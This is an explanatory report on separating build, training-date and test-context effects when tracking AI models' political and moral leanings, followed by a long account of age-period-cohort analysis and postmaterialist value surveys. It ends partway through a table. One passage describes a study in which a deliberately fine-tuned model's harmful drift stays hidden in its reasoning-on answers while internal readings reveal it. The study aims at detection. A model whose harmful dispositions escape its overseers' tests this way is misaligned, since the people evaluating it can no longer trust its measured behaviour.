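# Separating the effects of model generation, training date and test context when tracking the values of AI models

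## What is being tracked when a model's values are measured over time?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and their developers replace them every few months. Researchers who study the models' political and moral leanings give similar tests to successive versions and compare the results. Differences are easier to find than to explain, because a new version usually differs from the old one in several ways, and the test has often changed too.

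The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, is often used for such comparisons. Respondents agree or disagree with each proposition, and their answers place them on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). Desmarais (2025) reported in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that researchers at Peking University gave the test to several ChatGPT models and found that ChatGPT's position moved to the right over time but stayed on the libertarian left.

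Suppose a chatbot's newest version scores a point or two further to the political right than the last one. Any of several changes could have moved the result by itself. The developer has trained new weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, probably on text that runs to a later date. The company may also have changed the methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant, or the standing instructions it puts before every conversation. The researcher may have reworded the questions or replaced the program that marks the answers.

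### How a version is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). This gives the model most of its knowledge without making it an assistant. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with another question, about Germany. The model has not yet learned to answer questions, even though its weights already contain the information that the capital is Paris.

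Post-training teaches the model how to respond to prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. Surprisingly few pairs are enough; Timoneda cites work that succeeded with about 13,000, and even with 1,000. Preference optimisation usually follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces between four and nine answers to a prompt and people rank them. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, on those rankings and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly. Some developers skip the reward model, and some use another language model to rank the answers.

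Much of a model's politics can enter during post-training, because somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing and how to treat a user who disagrees. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on such matters. A developer can rerun post-training with new rules and rankings for each release, at far less cost than training from scratch.

A *model version* is one released set of trained weights, and a *lineage* is a series of versions from one developer that share a design, a data pipeline, training methods or the outputs of earlier versions. The name a researcher uses to query a model does not always refer to one version. Some names belong to a snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes that promise for the weights and configuration behind each model ID, but warns that the company can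 change the routing, safety classifiers and sampling software around them, with minor effects on behaviour. Other names are pointers, which the provider can move from one version to another. OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that the company moved the name "chat-latest" to a new snapshot in June, August and October 2026, so anyone who sent the same questions to that name in May and in November tested different models.

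The *data cutoff* is the date after which little or no text entered the training data. Providers sometimes give two dates. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but describes its knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025.

A *system prompt* is text that the provider places before the user's first message. It supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic says in *System prompts* that it periodically revises this text for its apps, and that the revisions do not apply to its API, which other people's software uses to query the model.

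Claude's move from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is a well-documented case of several things changing together. The releases were ten weeks apart, in February and April 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the data cutoff as August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Opus 4.7. The system prompt also changed, and Willison (2026) describes the edits in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A new passage allows Claude to decline a yes-or-no answer on contested issues and give a nuanced one instead, which is a problem for agree-or-disagree questionnaires run through the app. Anthropic also deleted a passage telling the model that Donald Trump is the current president. Willison attributes this deletion to the newer training data, so the later cutoff seems to have been one reason the prompt changed.

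Outsiders cannot reconstruct all of this. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, and the model described rules that are not in the published prompt.

### How answers become a score

In this kind of testing, a model's "values" are regularities in the positions it expresses and the choices it makes. Researchers can measure these without settling whether models hold values as people do. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define values as the positions underlying a model's responses to prompts that call for a judgment and not just a fact. A prompt asking whether a country should stop immigration qualifies, but one asking for the current immigration rate does not.

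Their procedure is a good specimen of how a *value score* comes about. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, 550 in all, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. The model answered every question five times, since language models choose their words partly at random and can answer differently on each occasion. Another language model, GPT-4o, served as the *grader*: for each answer it produced the probabilities that the answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Averaging over the five answers and then over the 50 questions leaves three numbers per topic:

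v(topic) = (mean P(support), mean P(neutral), mean P(oppose))

A shift between two models is the difference between their numbers. Two authors checked 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand and found 92% agreement.

Another team could reasonably make different decisions at almost every step, and the most awkward is how to treat refusals. On opinion surveys, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) mainly measures the share of questions answered directly, which tracks the model's willingness to answer rather than its opinions. Timoneda measures the two separately, because counting each refusal as a middling answer makes a model that refuses to answer look centrist.

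Sometimes a provider's restrictions force researchers to change the test procedure. Bhatia and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to 0.7 and read the grader's probabilities from GPT-4o's numerical output. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no such probabilities, so researchers can't use it as either the model under test or the grader without changing the procedure.

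### Three causes, defined by intervention

V(B, D, T) is the score of a model with build B and training data from period D, tested under conditions T. The build covers how the developer made the version, apart from the date of its data, including its design, size, choice of post-training examples, rules for raters and rewards. Test conditions include the wording of the questions, the grader, the system prompt, any tools and the interface. A team that tests two versions once each, around their release, gets two scores, V(B₁, D₁, T₁) and V(B₂, D₂, T₂). Each candidate cause of a difference between them corresponds to changing one variable while holding the other two fixed.

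A *generation effect* is the difference that would appear if the developer built the model in the new way from data of the same dates, and the researcher gave it the same test:

V(B₂, D₁, T₁) − V(B₁, D₁, T₁)

Bhatia and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small scale, fine-tuning one pretrained Llama 3 model on two different sets of examples. On immigration, one set raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, while the other raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The pretraining text, questions and grader were identical, but the comparison is not perfectly clean because the two sets do not come from exactly the same time. Fine-tuning can also move a model across the Political Compass. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), one fine-tuned model scored −4.00 on the economic axis and another scored +3.38.

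A *training-date effect* is what would appear if the developer kept the recipe and used data from another period:

V(B₁, D₂, T₁) − V(B₁, D₁, T₁)

Published cutoffs only partly help to identify training-date effects. Anthropic gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so a later cutoff cannot explain a difference among those three, though the mix of text in their training data could still differ. Human rankings can also change over time. Such a change is a training-date effect if raters apply the same rules but judge differently because opinion around them has shifted, and a build effect if the developer has rewritten the rules.

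A *prompt-era effect* appears when the same weights take another test:

V(B₁, D₁, T₂) − V(B₁, D₁, T₁)

Measuring this takes far less compute than measuring the other two because it requires no training, but the old version must still be available.

In a hypothetical example, the old version scores −4 on the economic axis under the old test, and the new version scores −2 under the new test. The old version scores −2.5 when given the new test. The change of test therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points, and the change of build and data accounts for the remaining half point under the new test. The three effects need not add up to the whole shift, because a switch to yes-or-no questions, for example, may greatly change the score of a version that tends to decline them and barely change its predecessor's. Sociologists face a related problem in surveys, where age, survey year and birth year change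 together.

The cause of a change matters because each cause has a different remedy. A developer who dislikes a generation effect can change the training examples, the instructions to raters or the reward. A developer who dislikes a training-date effect can change the mix of training text, but may instead decide that a model should change with the times. For a prompt-era effect, the developer should fix the test and leave the model alone, because retraining the model to cancel out a reworded question would give it a lean it did not have before.

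Developers use different remedies for the same problem. Anthropic found regressions in how its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and planned to address them in training for future releases. Since those prompt updates do not apply to the API, a researcher testing there would presumably still have found the regressions.

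### Scores and dispositions

Reports of value shifts tend to conflate three claims: that a score changed, that the model's dispositions changed, and that a particular cause changed them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. A score measures those tendencies only under one set of conditions.

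Even the claim about the score needs a check for noise. Kaplan imagines a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Models vary from one asking to the next and AI graders make mistakes, so the rise means little without knowing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ. Kaplan therefore runs a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model as though they came from different versions, so that any gap is noise. Published comparisons of released models rarely include such a check. The nearest thing Kaplan found was in the work of Chen and colleagues, who repeated questions to an unchanged version and got a different answer in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for another.

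A measured shift can be well outside the noise without reflecting a change in a model's dispositions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models twenty moral dilemmas, varying whether the question asked if they approved of an action or opposed it, and separately varying the order of the printed answers. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" to both questions. Flipping the question moved its apparent verdict by 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Of that 0.91, 0.70 came from a bias toward the word "no" and 0.21 from a bias toward the option printed last. If a research team changed "approve" to "oppose" between two rounds of a survey, this model would appear to have changed its values.

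A model's dispositions can also change while its score stays the same. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice of which a growing share was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked just like those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters, and the change was visible at 90%. Readings of the model's internal activity moved steadily across the whole range, and so did the answers when Kaplan switched reasoning off. This result comes from one small model whose drift was induced on purpose, and a second model in the study, which does not reason before answering, showed no such gap between internal activity and answers. But operators do shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have reported no shift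 for most of the range.

Timoneda's comparison of two releases of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is more informative than most. Identical scripted users discussed abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July, and the same grader scored both sets of answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The averages barely differ, at 5.10 and 4.72, when refusals are counted as 5. But among answers that took a position, Grok 3 scored 9.2 with strongly liberal users, while Grok 4.3 scored between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberals and continued to accommodate conservatives.

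Because the script and the grader stayed the same, a prompt-era effect is an unlikely explanation, although xAI could have changed something in the software around the model. The shift could still come from the build, the date of the data or both, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Timoneda says the data show a change in behaviour but not its cause. The new leaning fits Musk's public statements, but it could equally be a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody can test it further.

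## Why can age, period and cohort effects not be separated by statistics alone?

In the Grok comparison, two possible causes changed together. Survey researchers have struggled for decades with a stricter version of this problem. Suppose older people in a survey hold more traditional views than younger ones. They may have become more traditional as they aged, or they may have grown up in more traditional times and kept the views of their youth. Repeating the survey ten years later introduces a third possibility, that events in the meantime changed everybody's views.

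An *age effect* is a change that comes with getting older. A *period effect* is a change tied to the date of the survey that affects people of all ages. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people born at different times. Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* lists changes in how researchers define an outcome or collect data among the possible causes of period effects, so rewording a question could produce one even if nobody's opinion changed.

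Mason and colleagues set out the standard statistical model in 1973, using Americans' party loyalties as an example. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (Smith, 2020) returns to that example. Voters who came of age under the New Deal may have leaned Democratic for life. They may also have drifted toward the Republicans in middle age, and swung with everyone else in a year like 1964. Each of these influences could exist without the others. But a researcher who records them only as birth year, age and survey year has just two independent pieces of information, because any two of these determine the third. Anyone who turns 40 in 2010, for example, was born in 1970.

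### The additive model and how it fails

The standard model adds the three effects together:

outcome = constant + f(age) + g(period) + h(cohort) + error, where cohort = period − age

The curves f, g and h can have any shape, and researchers commonly give every age group, survey year and birth group a number of its own. Now take any number k. Add k × age to the first curve, subtract k × period from the second, and add k × cohort to the third. The prediction changes by

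k × age − k × period + k × cohort = k × (age − period + cohort) = 0

because cohort is period minus age. Every prediction for every respondent stays the same whatever k is, and so does every measure of how well the model fits. More respondents do not help. As the sociologists Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, explain, a larger sample reduces sampling error, but this problem would remain in an infinite one.

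An invented survey shows how bad this can get. It scores people on how traditional their values are, and the averages come out as follows:

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| Age 40 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Age 50 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

One researcher explains the table by saying that people become 3 points more traditional per decade as they age, that events push everyone 2 points away from tradition per decade, and that each cohort is 1 point more traditional than the cohort born ten years earlier. A second researcher says that people become 1 point less traditional per decade as they age, that events push everyone 2 points toward tradition per decade, and that each cohort is 3 points less traditional than the one born ten years earlier.

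Both accounts fit all nine cells exactly, but they disagree about the direction of every effect. In 2000, for example, the 30-year-olds score 50 and the 50-year-olds score 54. The first researcher explains the 4-point difference by adding 6 points for two decades of ageing and subtracting 2 for being born two decades earlier. The second subtracts 2 points for ageing and adds 6 for the earlier birth. Setting k to −4 points a decade turns the first account into the second.

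If the trends continue, both accounts also put 30-year-olds at 47 in 2030. Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that forecasts that extend the trends in straight lines do not suffer from the identification problem. The accounts differ only about why the numbers change, and therefore about what would happen if one of the causes stopped.

Regression usually isolates an effect by comparing cases that differ in one respect and match in the others, but no two people differ in only one of age, period and cohort. Bell (2020), in *Age period cohort analysis*, remarks that breaking the link between the three would take some kind of ageing technology or a time machine. A developer, by contrast, could in principle change a model's build without changing the dates of its data.

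Simpler study designs do not avoid the problem. A single survey in 2000 would find people 2 points more traditional for each extra decade of age, which is the age slope minus the cohort slope (a slope is the straight-line part of an effect). A panel study following people born in 1970 would find scores of 50, 51 and 52, a rise of 1 point a decade, which is the age slope plus the period slope. A researcher could report either number as "the effect of ageing", yet the two researchers above put that effect at 3 and −1.

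### What the data do determine

The panel study's number is still worth having. If a, p and c are the age, period and cohort slopes, adding k to a and subtracting it from p leaves a + p unchanged. The same happens with p + c. So the data fix two sums:

a + p = the trend within a cohort as it ages (here, +1 point a decade)

p + c = the trend between successive cohorts observed at the same age (here, −1 point a decade)

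The first sum appears along the table's diagonals and the second along its rows. In *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, Fosse (2023) calls them life-cycle change and social change, following the demographer Norman Ryder, whose 1965 essay made cohorts central to the study of social change. These names are easy to misread. For example, "life-cycle change" suggests ageing, but the sum would be just as large if ageing had no effect and events caused all the change. Bell also reports the statistician Rodgers's objection that such sums are often meaningless because the effects behind them remain unknown.

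Ryder himself saw no need for the separate effects, and called the search for them "a question without an answer". The two sums can be enough to describe a population. *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (Fosse and Winship, 2023) applied them to the strength of Americans' party identification, and found that it rose within cohorts as they aged and fell steeply from one cohort to the next, the same signs as in the invented table. Finding out whether ageing or decades of politics strengthened party ties takes more than the two sums.

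The data also determine how each effect bends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) traces this point back at least to work by Holford in 1983. Bending shows up in the second difference, which compares one step of a curve with the step before it:

second difference = f(age) − 2f(age − 1) + f(age − 2)

Adding k × age to the curve changes its second difference by k × (age − 2(age − 1) + (age − 2)), which is zero. Fannon and Nielsen (2018), in *Age-period cohort models*, build their whole approach on such quantities. In their example of the 2008 financial crisis, a researcher can ask whether household consumption changed more between 2008 and 2009 than between 2007 and 2008, even though nobody can extract the long-run period trend from the dates alone.

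Sudden events are therefore easy to detect. Bell and Jones (2020), in *Multilevel models for age–period–cohort analysis*, describe a study of deaths among British men that set aside the long-run trends and looked only for sharp departures from them. Mortality was unusually high in the early 1940s. It was also high throughout life for men born in 1919, and low for those born in 1948. Bell and Jones link the 1919 result to the Spanish flu and the 1948 result to the founding of the National Health Service.

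Gentle curves are harder to interpret. Suppose the age effects at three successive ages are 0, 3 and 4, so the outcome rises and then levels off. Their second difference, which measures the bend, is −2. Setting k to −4 changes the effects to 0, −1 and −4. The second difference is still −2, but the outcome now falls at an increasing rate. A researcher who reported only the bend would leave out whether the outcome rises or falls with age.

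Even the bends in these effects can be determined from the data only when age groups and survey dates come in steps of equal width. With annual surveys and five-year age groups, a researcher can add any pattern that repeats every five years to the period effects and subtract it from the cohort effects without changing any predictions. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) reviews this problem, including Holford's warning that analysts can mistake the resulting pattern for a real cycle.

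### The line of solutions

Imagine a three-dimensional graph with one axis for each slope. Before seeing any data, the true combination could be anywhere in it. The two known sums cut the possibilities down to a single straight line. For the invented survey, these are some of the points on it, in points per decade:

| Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
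| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | −3 |

The line is infinite in both directions. Moving along it raises or lowers the age and cohort slopes by the same amount, and changes the period slope by that amount in the opposite direction.

The table rules out many combinations of slopes. Slopes of 1, 1 and 1, for instance, are impossible because the trend within a cohort would then be 2 points a decade, and the table shows a trend of 1. Anyone who learned one of the three slopes from another source could work out the other two.

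Published graphs tend to show only one of the many combinations of age, period and cohort slopes that give the same predictions. Fannon and Nielsen drew the same set of predictions twice, once with age, period and cohort slopes of 3, 0 and 1 and once with slopes of 0, 3 and −2. The cohort graph slopes upward in the first version and downward in the second. They warn against drawing conclusions from any one of the three graphs in isolation, which limits the graphs' usefulness because readers naturally look at one at a time.

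### Methods that pick one point

Most proposed remedies select a single point on the line. The most common remedy is to leave out one variable, often without mentioning the identification problem. This sets that variable's entire effect to zero, including the bends, which the researcher could have tested.

Openly assuming that one slope is zero is more defensible, and the assumption can change a conclusion. Some studies had found that mental health worsens until midlife and then improves. Bell assumed no long-run period trend in a British panel that ran from 1991 to 2008, and found that mental health worsened throughout life. Bell and Jones concede that the assumption is arguably contentious, but think it no more so than any other that would produce an answer.

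Mason and colleagues proposed a constraint that looks much weaker. The researcher assumes that two neighbouring groups, such as two adjacent ages, have the same effect, and estimates everything else freely. In the invented survey, where all the trends are straight, setting ages 30 and 40 equal gives slopes of 0 for age, 1 for period and −2 for cohort. Setting the years 2000 and 2010 equal gives 1, 0 and −1, and setting the cohorts born in 1970 and 1980 equal gives 2, −1 and 0. All three versions fit perfectly, so the researcher cannot use the fit to choose between them.

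Rodgers objected in 1982 that a constraint of this kind seems trivial but is "exquisitely precise", and that small errors in it multiply. For example, suppose a researcher assumes that two adjacent years of age have the same effect when their effects really differ by a tenth of a point. Every slope can then be wrong by a tenth of a point a year, which adds up to an error of 7 points between people born 70 years apart.

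Defenders of the method replied that theory should justify the constraint, and occasionally it does. For example, Mason and Smith had grounds for treating the effects of ages 5–9 and 10–14 as equal in their study of tuberculosis. But Fosse and Winship find that most users chose their constraints arbitrarily. They suggest imposing several equalities at once, because researchers can test a set of constraints against the data but not a single one.

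The *intrinsic estimator*, which Fu, Yang and Land promoted from the early 2000s, replaces the researcher's choice with a fixed rule. It selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared effects. For the five points listed above, the squared slopes add up to 14, 5, 2, 5 and 14, so a simple version of the rule would select 1, 0 and −1. But there is no reason to expect the true effects of ageing, history and upbringing to have the smallest sum.

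What counts as nearest also depends on how the researcher writes the effects down. The invented survey has three age groups, three survey years and five birth cohorts. If the rule minimises the sum of the squared effects of all eleven groups, each measured from the average of its kind, the cohort slope counts for more because there are more cohorts. The solution moves to slopes of about 1.57 for age, −0.57 for period and −0.43 for cohort, so a period trend appears although the data have not changed.

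Luo and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* that this happens in published work. They reanalysed death rates among American women from 1960 to 1999, changing only the coding, which determines whether each effect is measured from the overall average or from a baseline group. That choice does not change the findings of an ordinary regression. With the intrinsic estimator, however, the period effects rose sharply after 1975 when measured from the average but were flat when measured from the first group in each category. For women born in 1870–74, estimated mortality was 2.74 times the overall average under the first coding and 1.65 times under the second. Luo and colleagues also proved that some coding exists for every point on the line of solutions that fit the data equally well, so an analyst could obtain any of those solutions by choosing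 the coding.

The estimator is unbiased and has low variance, as its supporters point out, but only as an estimate of the point nearest to zero, which need not be where the truth lies. Yang and Land themselves wrote that estimating the unidentifiable effects was not the objective. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) still describes the method as popular, while noting the complaint that its results depend on the number of categories and the choice of baseline.

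Yang and Land also proposed a multilevel model in 2006. Such models are common in education research, where each school shifts its pupils' results up or down by some amount. Here each respondent belongs to a survey year and a birth cohort, and the model treats the shifts for years and cohorts as random draws centred on zero. Age enters separately. Yang and Land argued that this resolved the identification problem, because age was now a quadratic curve and the three effects were no longer at the same level of analysis.

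Bell and Jones explain that the model produces a unique answer because its fitting procedure penalises large random shifts but not the age curve. In a panel that runs from 1991 to 2008 and covers people aged 18 to 70, the survey years span 17 years, while the birth years, from 1921 to 1990, span 69. A cohort trend of 1 point a year would require shifts ranging over 69 points. The same trend can be fitted as a period trend with shifts ranging over only 17 points, combined with an age slope of −1, which is not penalised. The model therefore tends to turn cohort trends into period trends.

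Fosse and Winship fitted the model to American survey data on political independence, trust in other people and vocabulary, and the cohort line had no overall slope in all three cases. It is unlikely that generations really differed so little on such different matters. Bell and Jones expect the opposite error in data that follow a few birth cohorts for many years. If they are right, the answer depends on how researchers collected the data, which has nothing to do with why people changed. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that Bayesian models that pull effects toward zero have a related bias.

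Researchers can still use multilevel models if they enter two of the trends explicitly, state the assumption that the third is zero, and defend it. They can also ignore the trends and interpret only sudden shocks, as in the British mortality study.

### Redefining the cohort effect

For Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, the mistake is in the question. They go back to Ryder, who thought that cohorts come to differ because the same events affect people of different ages in different ways. A war may change 20-year-olds for good and leave 60-year-olds much as they were. On this view a cohort effect *is* an interaction between age and period, and it makes no sense to look for a third effect on top of the other two. Their model is

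outcome = constant + age effect + period effect + age-by-period interaction

Each cohort lies along a diagonal of the age-by-year table. The new model measures departures from the age-plus-period pattern along that diagonal and can test whether they grow or fade as the cohort gets older. The older additive model cannot detect such changes because it assumes a cohort keeps the same advantage or disadvantage for life. The new model also has a unique solution without an arbitrary constraint.

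The model cannot detect steady cohort trends. Since cohort is period minus age, a steady trend of c × cohort equals c × period − c × age, which contains no interaction between period and age. For the invented survey, the model would give an age slope of 2, a period slope of −1 and no cohort effect, even though both researchers' accounts included a cohort trend. A curved cohort effect does show up as an interaction, because (period − age)² includes the product of period and age.

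Luo and Hodges accept that, in their terms, a change that affects all ages alike cannot be a cohort effect. This definition is coherent, but it excludes the kind of trend many researchers want to study. If each generation received a little more schooling than the last and kept a larger vocabulary for life as a result, most people would call that a difference between generations, but this model would assign the steady trend to age and period. The model is good for testing whether a recession hit the young harder than the old, but it cannot recover the slopes in the original question and is not meant to.

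### Settling for a range

Fosse and Winship recommend giving up on a single answer. A researcher who cannot defend an exact value for a slope may still be able to defend its sign, and the two known sums turn that modest claim into limits on the other slopes:

p = (a + p) − a

c = (p + c) − (a + p) + a

In the invented survey, a + p is 1 and p + c is −1. Suppose there is good reason to believe that people do not become less traditional as they age, so that a is at least 0. Then p = 1 − a can be at most 1, and c = a − 2 must be at least −2. This already rules out the second researcher's account, but the ranges have no limit at the other end. Suppose also that events did not push people away from tradition, so that p is at least 0. Then a can be at most 1, and c can be at most −1. Other pairs of assumptions do less well:

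| Assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age slope not negative | 0 or more | 1 or less | −2 or more |
| Age and period slopes not negative | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 |
| Age and cohort slopes not negative | 2 or more | −1 or less | 0 or more |
| Age and period slopes not positive | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The second row is the useful one because its two assumptions, neither of which is about cohorts, together imply that each cohort is between 1 and 2 points less traditional than the cohort born a decade earlier. In the third row, every range is open at one end because the age and cohort slopes rise and fall together along the line. The assumptions in the last row contradict the data, since two slopes that are zero or negative cannot add up to 1.

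Bends in the age curve can tighten the limits further. Fosse and Winship give an example in which the age and period slopes add up to 2, the period and cohort slopes add up to 1, and the departures from a straight line for eight successive age groups are −5, 0, 2, 3, 2, 0, −1.5 and −3. If the outcome never falls with age, as might be reasonable to assume for the risk of certain cancers, the age slope must be at least 2 to cancel the steepest drop between neighbouring groups, from 2 to 0. The period slope then cannot be positive, and the cohort slope must be at least 1. Assuming only that the age slope is not negative would allow a period slope as high as 2 and a cohort slope as low as −1. The tighter limits depend on a single pair of age groups, so a noisy average in either group would move all of them. Smoothing the curve first reduces that risk.

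The calculated limits can be wrong if the assumptions are wrong. Bell gives the example of mortality, where medical progress makes it seem safe to assume that period and cohort effects have not raised death rates. Worsening diets and rising obesity could have raised them, which would make the calculated ranges wrong. Assuming too much also leaves less to discover. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later-born cohorts. The calculation then limits the size of each trend, but the directions cannot count as findings.

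### Measuring what a date stands for

Age, period and cohort stand in for other causes, which a researcher may be able to measure instead. For political alienation, Fosse and Winship suggest marriage and children at home as causes linked to age, the unemployment rate and the sitting president for period, and education and the size of the birth cohort for cohort. Unemployment does not rise in a straight line over time, so replacing the survey year with the unemployment rate in the model breaks the exact link between the three variables.

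This works if the measurements capture everything that one of the three dates stands for. Suppose the researcher with the invented survey finds that economic conditions pushed people toward tradition by 1 point a decade, and assumes that nothing else about the passing years mattered. The estimated period slope is then 1, so the estimated age slope is 0 and the estimated cohort slope is −2. But if new media were also pushing people away from tradition by half a point a decade, the real period slope is 0.5, and the other two estimates are wrong by half a point too. Bell adds that it is often hard to tell which date a cause belongs to. For example, a medical advance might help everyone alive at the time, or only those who were children when it arrived.

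A less demanding approach is to compare groups that experienced the same years differently. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) uses measured conditions that vary between groups, such as house-price growth. If prices jumped in one state and stayed flat in another, comparing people of the same age and cohort in the two states cancels out whatever they share and leaves the effect of the jump. The comparison cannot recover a steady trend that affected every state equally, because that cancels out too.

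## What did surveys of human values find about generational replacement?

The longest-running argument about generations and values avoids the identification problem by assuming, roughly, that ageing by itself doesn't change people's values. Inglehart, in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), used surveys from six countries to suggest that values in rich societies were changing because each generation had grown up in different conditions from the one before. A country's average values could then change through *cohort replacement*, as older generations die and younger ones reach adulthood, even if nobody changes their mind.

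Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, breaks the theory into two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis holds that people most value what they are short of. People who feel poor or threatened want stable prices and public order, while people who feel safe care more about free expression and having a say. The socialisation hypothesis holds that these priorities form before adulthood and change little afterwards. Together they predict that an economic boom affects politics only fifteen or twenty years later, when the children who grew up in it begin to vote. The theory is about how secure people felt when young, which depends on the welfare state as well as on income.

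To test it, interviewers asked people to choose their country's two most important goals from a list of four:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving the people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart calls people who choose maintaining order and fighting rising prices *materialists*, people who choose more say in government and free speech *postmaterialists*, and everyone else mixed. The usual summary is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists, which can run from −100 to 100. A longer version of the list has twelve goals, but *Is Czech Society 'Post-materialist'?* (Rabušic, 2000) found that it failed in Czechoslovak surveys from 1990 and 1991, and went back to the four-goal list.

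In 1970, materialists aged 65 or over in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands outnumbered postmaterialists of the same age by more than 12 to 1. Among people under 25, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists. If age caused this difference, the young would become materialists as they grew older, and the overall balance between the two groups would stay the same.

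Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts through surveys up to 2006. He found that they did not generally become more materialist as they aged, and most ended slightly more postmaterialist than they began. All the cohorts became less postmaterialist in bad economic years, but they later recovered. Meanwhile, the three oldest cohorts died out of the sample and three younger ones entered. Across the six countries surveyed, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 there were slightly more postmaterialists than materialists.

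By then the process was slowing. The two youngest cohorts, born from 1966 onward, were if anything a little less postmaterialist than the two before them, and the gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts had shrunk to less than half its 1970 size. Inglehart blames stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. This explanation fits the theory, but he offered it after seeing the result.

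Education, rather than childhood security, may explain a lasting gap between cohorts. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, tested both explanations on surveys from eight countries and found that education mattered a great deal and economic conditions in youth hardly at all. Inglehart and Paul Abramson objected that the analysis left out everyone born before the Second World War, the people who had known most hardship. They also argued that long schooling is largely a sign of a comfortable childhood, since Germans who had stayed longer in school under Hitler were also more postmaterialist, which Nazi teaching can hardly explain. Duch and Taylor added the older cohorts and reported much the same result. If they are right, generational replacement should keep changing values for as long as schooling expands, even if the economy stagnates.

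### Working out replacement's share

Abramson and Inglehart measured the contribution of replacement by imagining a population in which nobody dies and nobody comes of age. They kept each cohort at its 1970 share of the population, gave it the score it had in a later year, and took the average. The contribution of replacement is the difference between this average and the real population's average in that later year.

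*Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies* (Abramson and Inglehart, 1992) concluded that replacement was the main cause of the trend in France, Italy and Ireland. It contributed in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark, and may have prevented a shift the other way in Belgium, where values barely moved. In their 1995 book, Abramson and Inglehart estimated the effect for the original six countries, where about 40% of the adult population was replaced between 1970 and 1992 and the index rose by 19 points. Without replacement it would have risen by only 2, so replacement accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the change.

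They had projected values forward from 1985 by assuming that only generational replacement would change them, but by 1990 postmaterialism had grown more than they expected. All six cohorts they could follow had become more postmaterialist. They acknowledged that nobody can estimate future period effects the way demographers can estimate future births and deaths.

Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, extended the series to 1999 with data from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey across European Union countries. These are the index scores for three of the years, with each cohort's share of the sample in brackets:

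| Born | 1970 | 1981 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1905 | −52 (17%) | −50 (4%) | −25 (under 1%) |
| 1906–1915 | −44 (15%) | −53 (13%) | −26 (1%) |
| 1916–1925 | −31 (14%) | −46 (13%) | −38 (6%) |
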